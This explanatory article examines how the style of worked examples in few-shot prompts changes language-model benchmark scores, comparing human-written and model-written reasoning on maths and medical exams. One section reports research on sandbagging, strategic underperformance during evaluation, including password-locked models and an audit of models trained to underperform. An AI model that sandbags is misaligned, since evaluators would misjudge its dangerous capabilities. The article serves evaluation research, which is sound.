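# How the style of worked examples in a prompt can understate what a language model can do

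## How a benchmark score is produced from a prompt with worked examples

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a language model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and developers and governments use some of them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Many scores come from prompts that contain worked examples. The evaluator puts a few other questions and their solutions before the test question, and the model then writes its own solution. The style of the example solutions, such as their length and layout, can change the same model's score. If the style suits the model poorly, the score understates what the model can do.

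A prompt is all the text that the evaluator gives the model. A solved example in the prompt is called an exemplar, or demonstration. A few-shot prompt has one or more exemplars, and a 5-shot prompt has five. A zero-shot prompt has the test question and perhaps an instruction, but no exemplars. Many exemplars include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. The term also covers reasoning that the model writes. The survey *Igniting Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treats an exemplar as a triple (x, r, y): a question x, its reasoning r and its answer y. Exemplar style is everything that can vary while x and y stay fixed. This is mostly the reasoning r (who wrote it, how long it is and how many steps it spells out), but it also includes the wording and layout of the whole exemplar.

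### Where these prompts came from

Few-shot prompting spread with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each new task, adjusting its parameters on thousands of solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the parameters unchanged and put solved examples in the prompt, typically as many as would fit, which was between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

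Problems that need several steps were harder, and three benchmarks of such problems matter most here. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, about 1,000 of them for testing. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. MedQA, from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), has multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. Its English part has 12,723 four-option questions, 1,273 of them for testing.

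These benchmarks differ in whether they include worked solutions that an evaluator can use as exemplars. GSM8K and MATH come with full solutions. Cobbe and colleagues asked GSM8K's writers to explain their work but let each use their own style, so exemplars drawn from that set vary in style. MedQA gives an answer letter but no reasoning, so *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) leaves MedQA's explanation field empty when it converts several datasets to a common format. Anyone who wants a chain of thought in a MedQA exemplar has to write it or have a model generate it.

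In 2021, the evidence on whether written reasoning helped was mixed. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model that solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote a full solution first and 5.2% when it gave the answer directly. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they wrote out steps before answering.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) moved the reasoning into the prompt. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, each with a few short sentences of reasoning, and used the same eight on every free-response maths benchmark they tried, without tuning the wording. On GSM8K, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 17.9% with answer-only exemplars and 56.9% with these. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent reasoning that made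 no sense.

The eight exemplars became a standard prompt for GSM8K. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large test suite, formats its GSM8K prompts in a similar way. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) still took exemplars from the set three years after they were published. Many published scores therefore depend on a prompt that a few researchers wrote once, without first trying alternatives.

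Soon after, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised a model's score without exemplars by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model with further training to follow instructions, on the same GSM8K questions with four different prompts. It scored 10.4% with a plain zero-shot prompt and 40.7% with the added sentence. With eight exemplars, it scored 15.6% when they showed only answers and 48.7% when they included reasoning.

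### From test question to score

An evaluator makes several choices that can each change the benchmark score, starting with which exemplars to put in the prompt. Brown and colleagues drew a new set at random from the task's training questions for each test question. Where they could, they also tried several numbers of exemplars on a separate development set and kept the best. Wei and colleagues used one fixed set throughout, which makes the score depend on a single style instead of averaging over many, as random drawing does.

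The next step is to put each question into a prompt template, which is the fixed text and markers around the question. Kojima and colleagues put "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the space for the answer. A typical MedQA template has the word "Question", the question, the lettered choices and then "Answer:". In a few-shot prompt, the template repeats, with the answer filled in for each exemplar and left blank for the test question. Chat models need more markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

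Even when a prompt contains no worked examples, its layout can determine whether a model appears competent. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, compared two common ways to ask a multiple-choice question. The "cloze" layout gives the question alone and checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. The other layout lists the options with letters and checks which letter gets the highest probability. Neither layout was fair to both of the models described here. On the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with the cloze layout and 26.5% with letters, which is about what guessing would give. On the harder part, Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with cloze and 81.3% with letters.

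The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator's software picks one. In greedy decoding, which Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both used, the software always picks the most probable token. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer instead raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4% with the same eight exemplars. In some multiple-choice tests, such as the ARC comparison, the software only compares the probabilities of the options. The model generates no text in these tests, so it cannot reason in writing.

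A program called the answer extractor then finds the final answer in the output. Kojima and colleagues' extractor for few-shot prompts searches for the phrase "The answer is" and takes the first number after it. If the phrase is missing, it searches backwards from the end of the text. On MATH, the extractor takes the contents of the command that draws a box around the final answer. Exemplars help because they end in the phrase or format that the extractor searches for, and the model tends to end its output the same way. An extractor that searches in the wrong place marks correct answers wrong, which lowers the score even though the model's reasoning is no worse.

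The extracted answer is then compared with the answer key. A letter or a whole number is easy to check. The MATH benchmark needs rules so that 0.5 matches 1/2 and an answer with a missing unit is still accepted. Free text is harder to check because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best tools for recognising equivalent wordings are the language models being tested. The difficulty of checking answers is a large part of why benchmarks favour multiple choice and short numerical answers.

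Last, the evaluator scores each question one if the answer matches and zero if it does not, then averages these scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results that differ by several percentage points. The average also has sampling error, because the benchmark might have contained other questions of the same kind. With about 1,000 test questions, as in GSM8K, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly three points either way. Two prompts tried on the same questions share some of that error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score alone.

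### Why a model copies the style of its exemplars

A language model learns to predict text from what came before it, and documents tend to be consistent. A textbook that solves its first three problems in one line each will probably solve the fourth in one line too. A few-shot prompt is like such a document with the last solution missing, so the most probable continuation is a solution that resembles the others in length, detail and layout.

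This illustration is invented, and the continuations are what one would expect, not real model output. The worked example's question is "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The test question is "A library has 7 shelves with 24 books each. Readers borrow 39 books and return 15. How many books are on the shelves?"

| Exemplar style | Solution in the exemplar | Likely continuation for the test question |
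|---|---|---|
| Terse | 6 × 8 − 19 = 29. The answer is 29. | 7 × 24 − 39 + 15 = 144. The answer is 144. |
| Stepwise | There are 6 trays with 8 rolls on each. That makes 6 × 8 = 48 rolls. The baker sells 19 of them, so 48 − 19 = 29 are left. The answer is 29. | There are 7 shelves with 24 books on each. That makes 7 × 24 = 168 books. Readers borrow 39, so 168 − 39 = 129 are left. They return 15, so 129 + 15 = 144. The answer is 144. |

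Both exemplars are correct and end in the same phrase, so an extractor can read them equally well. After the terse exemplar, the model has to produce 144 right after the equals sign, without writing down any intermediate results. After the stepwise exemplar, it writes 168 and 129 first and can then use them. A model that can do each small sum reliably, but not all of them at once, would get the question right with the stepwise prompt and wrong with the terse one.

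Wei and colleagues report a real case of this kind, using a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the worked example in the prompt gave only "The answer is 11" as its solution, the model replied in the same form and gave 27. When the worked example included two short steps of reasoning, the model wrote two short steps of its own and reached the correct answer, 9.

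Copying exemplars can also help a model, because they show what kind of answer the evaluator wants. LAMBADA is a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without exemplars, nothing in the prompt indicates that the passage ends after one more word, so the model gives some probability to longer continuations that are also good English. Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and put solved examples first, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. But even correct exemplars can lower a score. With only one, GPT-3's accuracy fell to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs several to pick up the pattern. The smallest model in the family did almost 20% worse with the few-shot version than with no exemplars.

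### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much a model depends on its exemplars also depends on its training. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has learned only to continue text. If an evaluator gives it a bare question, it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, so exemplars are the natural way to show it the task. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to answer requests, often using people's ratings of its replies. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that next-token training alone makes models good at few-shot tasks, and that later training on human feedback helps zero-shot performance in particular.

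A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Such a model writes a chain of thought whether or not the prompt contains one, so a terse exemplar conflicts with its training. An instruction to reason step by step can have the same effect on an instruction-tuned model. Cheng and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and included this instruction in every prompt, with or without exemplars. Results for GPT-3 or PaLM therefore need checking before anyone applies them to a current model.

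### Elicitation, underelicitation and sandbagging

Getting a model to show an ability it has is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several methods, including better prompts, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of many responses, and software that lets the model work in repeated steps. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Fine-tuning is another method. Exemplar style is a small part of elicitation, but nearly every few-shot benchmark requires choosing one.

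Underelicitation occurs when a test scores a model below what it can do because the test did not bring the ability out. This presupposes a difference between having an ability and showing it, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines informally. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary. Similarly, a worked example can fairly show how to lay out a solution, but not supply the facts needed for the test question.

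Greenblatt and colleagues accept that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. The elicitation gap is the shortfall between the score obtained and the best score reachable by a stated set of methods.

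A low score can also result from sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategic underperformance during evaluation, distinct from both ordinary failure and refusing a request on safety grounds. When a terse worked example leads a model to skip steps, the model is continuing the text in the way its training makes likely, not underperforming strategically, and the fault lies with the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes the two problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers following the code should use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and model deception.

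Sandbagging and harmless underperformance are distinct in principle but hard to tell apart from a score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation" for any technique that removes underperformance, whatever the cause, and "detection" for determining which of the two it was. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model the researchers had trained to underperform. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an increase did not identify which models had been sandbagging.

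## Four explanations of a score that changes with the prompt

Suppose a model takes the same medical benchmark twice, first with worked examples whose reasoning doctors wrote, then with examples whose reasoning the model wrote, and it scores higher the second time. Researchers have explained differences like this in four ways. With the first prompt, the model may have reasoned worse than it can. It may have answered about equally well both times, while the answer extractor missed more of its correct answers the first time. The difference may come from a weakness that older models have and newer ones don't. Or there may be no single ability behind the two scores, because a score is always a property of the model and the prompt together. These explanations call, in order, for a better prompt, a better extractor, no worked examples at all, and a fuller description of the test.

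### Hidden ability

On this explanation, the model can solve problems that it fails with the standard prompt, and the lower score is due to that prompt. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. So if new reasoning in the worked examples leads to better answers, and that reasoning contains no facts that the test questions need, the model was already able to give those answers.

Researchers at Microsoft made this case about the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on medical exams. Some of them had earlier tested it with a deliberately simple prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) later searched for better prompts and concluded that GPT-4 had "deep specialist capabilities" that the simple prompt had not brought out. One of their changes was to use worked examples with reasoning written by GPT-4. They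 had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question, and kept the reasoning only where the answer matched the key. They compared the resulting examples with ones that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google.

Nori and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might do better with its own reasoning. That reasoning may suit the model's strengths and limitations, and the clinicians' version may contain unstated assumptions that do not hold for every question. They also noticed that GPT-4 wrote at greater length and in smaller steps. This could be a third reason, since models tend to copy the length and detail of their worked examples. A doctor writing for other doctors can leave out obvious steps, but a model that copies this style leaves out steps it may need.

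Greenblatt and colleagues argue that prompting does not reliably bring out a model's best performance. They cite Perez and colleagues, who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They call a capability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does not know which one. If a hidden capability is dangerous, a developer who relies on a poor score could release a model that should have stayed private.

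It is less clear how often this happens. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, partly because they knew of only a few natural cases to study. Their experiments prove that ordinary prompts can fail to reveal an ability, but they don't measure how much ability an ordinary benchmark prompt hides.

### Measurement error

The second explanation is that the model gives about the same number of correct answers with each prompt, but the marking program recognises fewer of them when they come in an unexpected form.

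*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be odd if rewording an instruction made an instruction-tuned model much less capable, because developers train such models on many tasks worded in many ways so that users do not have to follow a template. The usual marking methods look for an answer in a fixed format or compare the probabilities of the listed options. Newer models word their answers more freely, so these rigid methods miss more of the correct ones. Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer, and concluded that marking was responsible for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research.

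Their prompts varied the wording of the instruction and the format of the answer, not the reasoning in worked examples. But the argument also applies to the style of worked examples, since a model tends to end its answer the way the examples end theirs, and an answer extractor can read some endings more reliably than others.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, makes the same argument about training. Reinforcement learning on maths problems often raises a model's score on unrelated multiple-choice tests, which developers take as a sign that the learning has transferred. The training can also teach the model to put its final answer in a box, where many extractors look first. To separate the two effects, Lyu marks the same stored outputs with two extractors: the usual one, and one that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. The method works just as well for two prompts,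 A and B:

- Reported change = score with B − score with A, using the usual extractor.
- Change in answers = score with B − score with A, using the more thorough extractor.
- Change in reading = reported change − change in answers.

In an invented example, the usual extractor gives 60% with prompt A and 70% with prompt B, and the thorough one gives 71% and 73%. Of the usual extractor's ten-point gain, two points come from better answers and eight from how that extractor reads them.

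### A fading problem

Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models already know what exemplars once taught. They compare models to human learners, among whom novices study worked examples to learn how to solve a problem and set out the answer, while experts rely on what they know. They suggest that recent models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that a few more examples only show them the expected format. They accept that exemplars improve the reasoning of weaker and older models, so they see no conflict with earlier studies that found a benefit.

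If they are right, an evaluator testing a strong model can leave out the worked examples. Their style then can't lower the score, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a doctor or a model should write the reasoning.

Leaving out the exemplars would not remove the prompt's effect entirely, since a zero-shot prompt still has a template and usually an instruction. Cheng and colleagues used both in their zero-shot prompts, and they tested only mathematics. They also suspect that exemplars led one model, Ministral-8B, to copy oversimplified reasoning. That would be an example of the harm the hidden-ability explanation describes, although leaving out the exemplars would prevent it.

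### No ability apart from a prompt

Many developers of evaluation software and test suites doubt that any one prompt gives a model's true score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* treats prompting as a form of "adaptation", a procedure that turns a language model into a system for making predictions on a task. The score therefore belongs to the whole system, and a different prompt makes a different system. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* describes leaderboard scores as "joint outcomes of the model and the evaluation pipeline". In the practical guide *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) recommends reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", where the sentence has to name the model and the test conditions as well as the number.

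The argument for a fixed public prompt is that it makes scores comparable. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores for the same models on the same science test and found large disagreements, because the sources had used different layouts and numbers of exemplars. They concluded that "model X scores Y" generally cannot be interpreted without a clear evaluation standard. Their own standard includes one hand-picked 5-shot prompt for each task. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) responded to a similar problem by using simple, standardised prompts and making them all public. A shared prompt may not bring out the best in any model, but it prevents one developer from using a more favourable prompt than another.

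*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* adds a reason not to search for the best prompt. It treats prompts as user behaviour and says people may want different models to work well with similar prompts. If so, a model that needs unusual wording has a real shortcoming, and a score that reflects this is accurate as a measure of how well the model would serve them.

The same authors admit that identical prompts can be unfair. They gave five exemplars to T0++, a model designed for zero-shot prompts, and found that the most favourable prompt differs from model to model. Biderman and colleagues go further. They discuss GPT-NeoX-20B, which did well on school science questions in the cloze layout but did no better than guessing when the options had letters. If the lettered layout had been standard since GPT-3, they suggest, researchers could have decided that the model's training data was worthless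 and wasted many hours of work and computing on the wrong problem. Everyone would have made the same mistake because everyone would have compared models in the same way. Calling it a mistake, though, assumes that the model could do something the standard prompt did not show. So these authors favour default prompts for comparison without believing that the resulting score fully describes a model's ability.

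Others accept that scores depend on prompts but reject testing with a single fixed prompt. *State of What Art?* (2024) proposes reporting a model's average score over many prompts for developers who want to know how robust it is, and its score on its best prompt for someone choosing a model for a product.

### What each explanation predicts

Four tests help to separate the explanations. The table includes some predictions that researchers made themselves and others that follow from their arguments.

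| Test | Hidden ability | Measurement error | Fading problem | No ability apart from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-mark the same outputs with a better extractor | The gap between prompts remains | Most of the gap disappears | Strong models do as well without exemplars as with them | No definite prediction, since the extractor is also part of the test |
| Change who wrote the exemplars' reasoning | The score changes because the model reasons differently | The score changes only if the answers change in form or position | Scores of weaker models change, those of strong models hardly do | The score may change, and the best author may differ between models |
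| Test stronger models | No definite trend, since gaps may move to harder tasks | Rigid marking still produces gaps, perhaps larger ones | The effect of exemplars shrinks towards zero | No definite trend |
| Rank models under many prompts | Rankings change if a prompt suits some models better than others | Rankings mostly agree once the marking is sound | Rankings of strong models do not depend on exemplars | Rankings change, so each holds only for the prompts behind it |

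Re-marking is the cleanest of these tests because the outputs stay the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, distinguishes it from changing the prompt, which produces new outputs. A new score can then reflect different answers, a different place for the answer in the text, or both. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison also changed more than the marking, because the older method compared the probabilities of the options, while their judge read text that the model had generated.

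A gap can remain after re-marking even if the model reasoned no worse. Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may generate, and Verma shows that a low limit can stop a model before it writes its answer, in which case no extractor can recover it. Exemplars with long reasoning make this more likely, because the model tends to write at similar length. Evaluators therefore have to check that the outputs are complete before they attribute a remaining gap to reasoning.

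Model-written reasoning is often longer and more detailed, so a higher score may be due to the extra detail rather than the change of author. Either cause would fit the hidden-ability explanation, which requires only that the model reasons better with the new exemplars. An evaluator deciding how to write exemplars would still want to know which cause raised the score.

The ranking test is little help in estimating how far a score falls below a model's ability. A poor prompt could lower every model's score by ten points without changing the ranking. Stable rankings therefore support using a common prompt to compare models, but not to judge what any one of them can do.

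### Which explanations can be true together

Hidden ability and measurement error can both contribute to the same gap. In the invented example, two points came from better answers and eight from how the answers were read. The disagreement is about how much each contributes. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, converted answers to a common set of letters before comparing them, and still found that models changed their answers, especially when the options were reordered. Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain every kind of prompt sensitivity. Lyu found that how answers were read accounted for most of the gain in several smaller models but almost none in a larger one, and treats its share as dependent on the models, the prompt and the extractors together.

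Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation software had been missing correct zero-shot answers on GSM8K, which made worked examples look more useful than they were. This measurement error also supports part of the fading-problem explanation.

The hidden-ability and fading-problem explanations can both be true if they apply to different models. They conflict over a strong model on a few-shot test, because the style of the exemplars cannot worsen the model's reasoning if the model ignores them. If their style does worsen its reasoning, published few-shot scores for that model may be too low, even though a zero-shot test would avoid the problem.

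Anyone can accept that a score needs a description of its prompt, whichever of the other explanations they favour. The stronger claim, that a model has no abilities beyond its scores with particular prompts, contradicts the hidden-ability explanation. The two sides still partly agree, because Greenblatt and colleagues also define ability in terms of prompts. They count an ability if any reasonable prompt brings it out, whereas a benchmark score usually describes performance with one prompt. A score from a shared prompt can be enough to compare two models under the same conditions, but an evaluator who needs to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm has to consider the best prompt that person might find.

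## Reasoning written by people compared with reasoning written by models

In 2023, Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedQA with two sets of worked examples. It scored 83.8% when clinicians had written the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it. With the second set, it got about 39 more of the 1,273 questions right and made about a fifth fewer errors. Both prompts had five fixed examples, and GPT-4 answered each question once, so the gain did not come from voting over several answers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result raises the question of whether experts' worked examples hold a model back on any few-shot benchmark.

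### The Medprompt procedure

The comparison was part of a larger study of Medprompt, a prompting method that Nori and colleagues developed for medical exams. Medprompt's worked examples came from a pool of training questions with explanations written by GPT-4. The researchers discarded the questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly. This filter lets some bad reasoning through, because a model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this but found the filter effective.

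The full method has two more parts. For each test question, a program searches the pool for the five training questions closest in meaning and uses them as exemplars. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most frequent answer becomes the final one. Shuffling the options reduces the effect of an option's position on the final answer.

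With all three parts, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 81.4% for a simple 5-shot prompt without reasoning. When Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time, chain of thought contributed most, at 3.4 points, while few-shot examples and shuffled voting contributed 2.2 points each. They warn that these figures depend on the order in which they added the parts.

Trying many prompts on the same questions can produce one that works well only on those questions. To check for this, the researchers set aside a random fifth of each of their nine datasets and did not look at it until the final test. The full method averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the held-out ones, so they had probably not tailored it to the questions they had seen. But they checked only the method as a whole and did not separately check the comparison between clinicians' and GPT-4's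 reasoning. The check also can't show why one prompt did better than another.

### What a difference of 3.1 points can show

Part of the difference could be due to chance. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.838 × 0.162 + 0.869 × 0.131) / 1,273] ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The observed difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points. GPT-4's reasoning therefore probably has some advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

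This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because GPT-4 answered the same questions with both prompts. A more precise calculation would use the number of questions that GPT-4 got right with only one of the prompts. If there were 150 of these, for example, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. Nori and colleagues report only the total for each prompt.

Neither calculation accounts for the choice of exemplars. The study compared one set of five exemplars from clinicians with one set of five from GPT-4, and another group of clinicians might have written exemplars that worked better or worse. Removing this uncertainty would require several sets from each kind of author, not just more exam questions.

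Even if the difference is real, it may not be caused by whether a person or a model wrote the explanations. Nori and colleagues print the two explanations of one exemplar side by side. The question describes a marathon runner with pain on the right side of his ribs and asks which muscle would help correct the problem. After a stock opening, the clinicians wrote a single sentence saying that only one of the listed muscles, the pectoralis minor, starts from the third to fifth ribs. The reader has to work out why that matters. GPT-4's explanation is more than twice as long. It names the main muscle involved in breathing out, notes that this muscle is not among the options, and explains how the pectoralis minor can lower the ribs when the shoulder blade is held still.

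The two explanations differ in author, length and how much of the argument they spell out, as do the two full sets of exemplars. GPT-4's exemplars also came only from questions it had answered correctly, a filter that was not applied to the clinicians' exemplars. The researchers do not state whether both prompts used the same five questions. The experiment shows that one set worked better than the other on this benchmark, but not which difference was responsible.

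### Earlier tests of experts' examples

Eight months before Medprompt, some of the same researchers tested whether experts choose better example questions for a prompt. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) compared examples that a panel of clinicians had helped select with examples drawn at random. GPT-4 scored about one point higher with the clinicians' examples on four-option MedQA, but 0.4 to 1.0 points higher with the random examples on the other three tests. The researchers called the differences negligible.

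These prompts showed answers without reasoning, so the experiment tested who chose the questions, not who wrote the explanations. Putting its MedQA results next to those from the Medprompt study gives a rough idea of what each change was worth:

| Five exemplars given to GPT-4 | MedQA score, four options |
|---|---|
| Random questions, answers only | 81.4% |
| Questions selected with clinicians, answers only | 82.3% |
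| Clinicians' reasoning and answers | 83.8% |
| GPT-4's reasoning and answers | 86.9% |

The rows come from two studies, and the clinicians' exemplars came from two different versions of Med-PaLM, so comparisons between rows are not controlled. Still, GPT-4 scored only 1.5 points higher with the clinicians' reasoning than with answers alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinicians' explanations may have done little to help GPT-4 without harming it.

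Reasoning written by people lowered scores in an experiment at Google. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, kept the exemplar questions and answers fixed and changed only the reasoning, which they call a rationale. They used four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) and classifying the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2). For each task they wrote reasoning for four to six exemplars. They then removed the reasoning from one exemplar, showed PaLM-540B the other exemplars, and sampled 1,024 replacements for the missing reasoning. They discarded the replacements that led to a wrong answer, picked one of the rest at random to put in the prompt, and measured the score again. They repeated this for each exemplar in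 turn.

Replacing one explanation could substantially raise or lower the score. PaLM's explanations often did better than the human ones. On e-SNLI, WiC and SST-2, the prompt with only human explanations did significantly worse than a prompt with no reasoning. These tasks need little step-by-step reasoning, so the result does not directly apply to mathematics or medical exams.

This experiment controls for more than the Medprompt comparison does. The exemplar questions stayed the same, and PaLM generated its explanations after being given human ones, so it probably copied much of their length and layout. In Wang and colleagues' printed examples, the human and model explanations are about equally short. One human explanation reads "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time", and one of PaLM's reads "Smiling and waving is not frowning". Large differences in length are therefore unlikely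 to explain all the changes in score. But scores also varied from one PaLM explanation to another, and they might have varied as much between explanations written by two people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wording affects scores than that models write better explanations than people do.

To avoid relying on any one set of explanations, the researchers used a "rationale-augmented ensemble", in which the model produces many answers with reasoning and the most common answer is chosen. They tried three ways of getting varied answers: sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt, changing the order of the exemplars, and replacing human explanations in the prompt with PaLM's. Each ensemble combined 40 outputs. Sampling the model's output instead of using greedy decoding mattered most. When they sampled, a fixed prompt with human reasoning did about as well as prompts with PaLM's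 reasoning. If that holds more generally, a poor choice of who writes the explanations does less harm when an evaluator samples many answers to each question.

### Separating the author from correctness

Medprompt's filter leaves open whether GPT-4's reasoning worked well because GPT-4 wrote it or because it led to correct answers. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the human-written solutions in the MATH benchmark with solutions from the model being tested, using prompts of 16 to 128 exemplars. For two Qwen3 reasoning models, they used the first solution the model produced, right or wrong. For two instruction-tuned models, they deliberately used solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The scores below are averages over five orderings of the exemplars.

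| Model under test and topic | Model's solutions used | Exemplars | Score with human solutions | Score with own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | First produced | 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| | | 64 | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | First produced | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| | | 64 | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Wrong answers only | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% |
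| | | 64 | 26.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Wrong answers only | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| | | 64 | 57.7% | 60.8% |

The solutions were not filtered for correct answers, so filtering cannot explain these gains. Chung and colleagues attribute them to a model being able to follow its own reasoning more easily. They also argue that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger, but in these averages the larger Qwen3 model gained more. The 14-billion-parameter model gained between 3.0 and 4.5 points from its own solutions, depending on the number of exemplars, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained between 0.2 and 3.0.

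They also gave Qwen3-8B solutions from a larger model in the same family. The larger model's solutions worked better with 16 or 32 exemplars, by 2.6 and 2.1 points, but Qwen3-8B's own worked better with 64 or 128, by 2.9 and 7.4 points. Most benchmark prompts have far fewer than 64 exemplars, so the results for short prompts are more relevant, and they do not favour a model's own reasoning over a stronger model's.

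Another of their tests suggests that, in short prompts, these reasoning models gain little from having an explanation that matches each question. They kept every exemplar's question and answer but replaced all the reasoning with the first exemplar's. With 16 exemplars, this made no difference to Qwen3-8B's geometry score and raised Qwen3-14B's by 0.8 points. The scores dropped only with 128 exemplars, by 1.3 and 2.5 points respectively.

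The comparison between human and model solutions does not control for length. A solution in MATH can be very brief, and a model may write much more for the same problem. Llama's score with the human solutions also varied with the order of the exemplars, with a standard deviation of up to 8 points, so its 12-point gain at 16 exemplars may partly reflect this sensitivity to order.

The result can depend heavily on the set-up. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) asked Claude models to judge whether one concept is essential to another, such as verbal communication to mentoring. Explanations written by a model mostly worked better than those that experts had recorded while settling their disagreements, but in one 3-shot test they worked worse. The researchers had generated six explanations for each exemplar and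 kept the ones that did best on validation questions. They didn't select the experts' explanations this way, so the model's explanations had an advantage unrelated to who wrote them.

In the other study, human explanations gave better results than automatically generated ones when the prompt contained one exemplar. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) asked models whether the abstracts of medical papers met reporting standards. This task depends on how experts apply a standard, such as whether they count eligibility criteria as stated when an abstract only implies who could take part. A human explanation can show how experts decide such cases, but one written by a model may not reflect their practice.

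### Examples that the model invents

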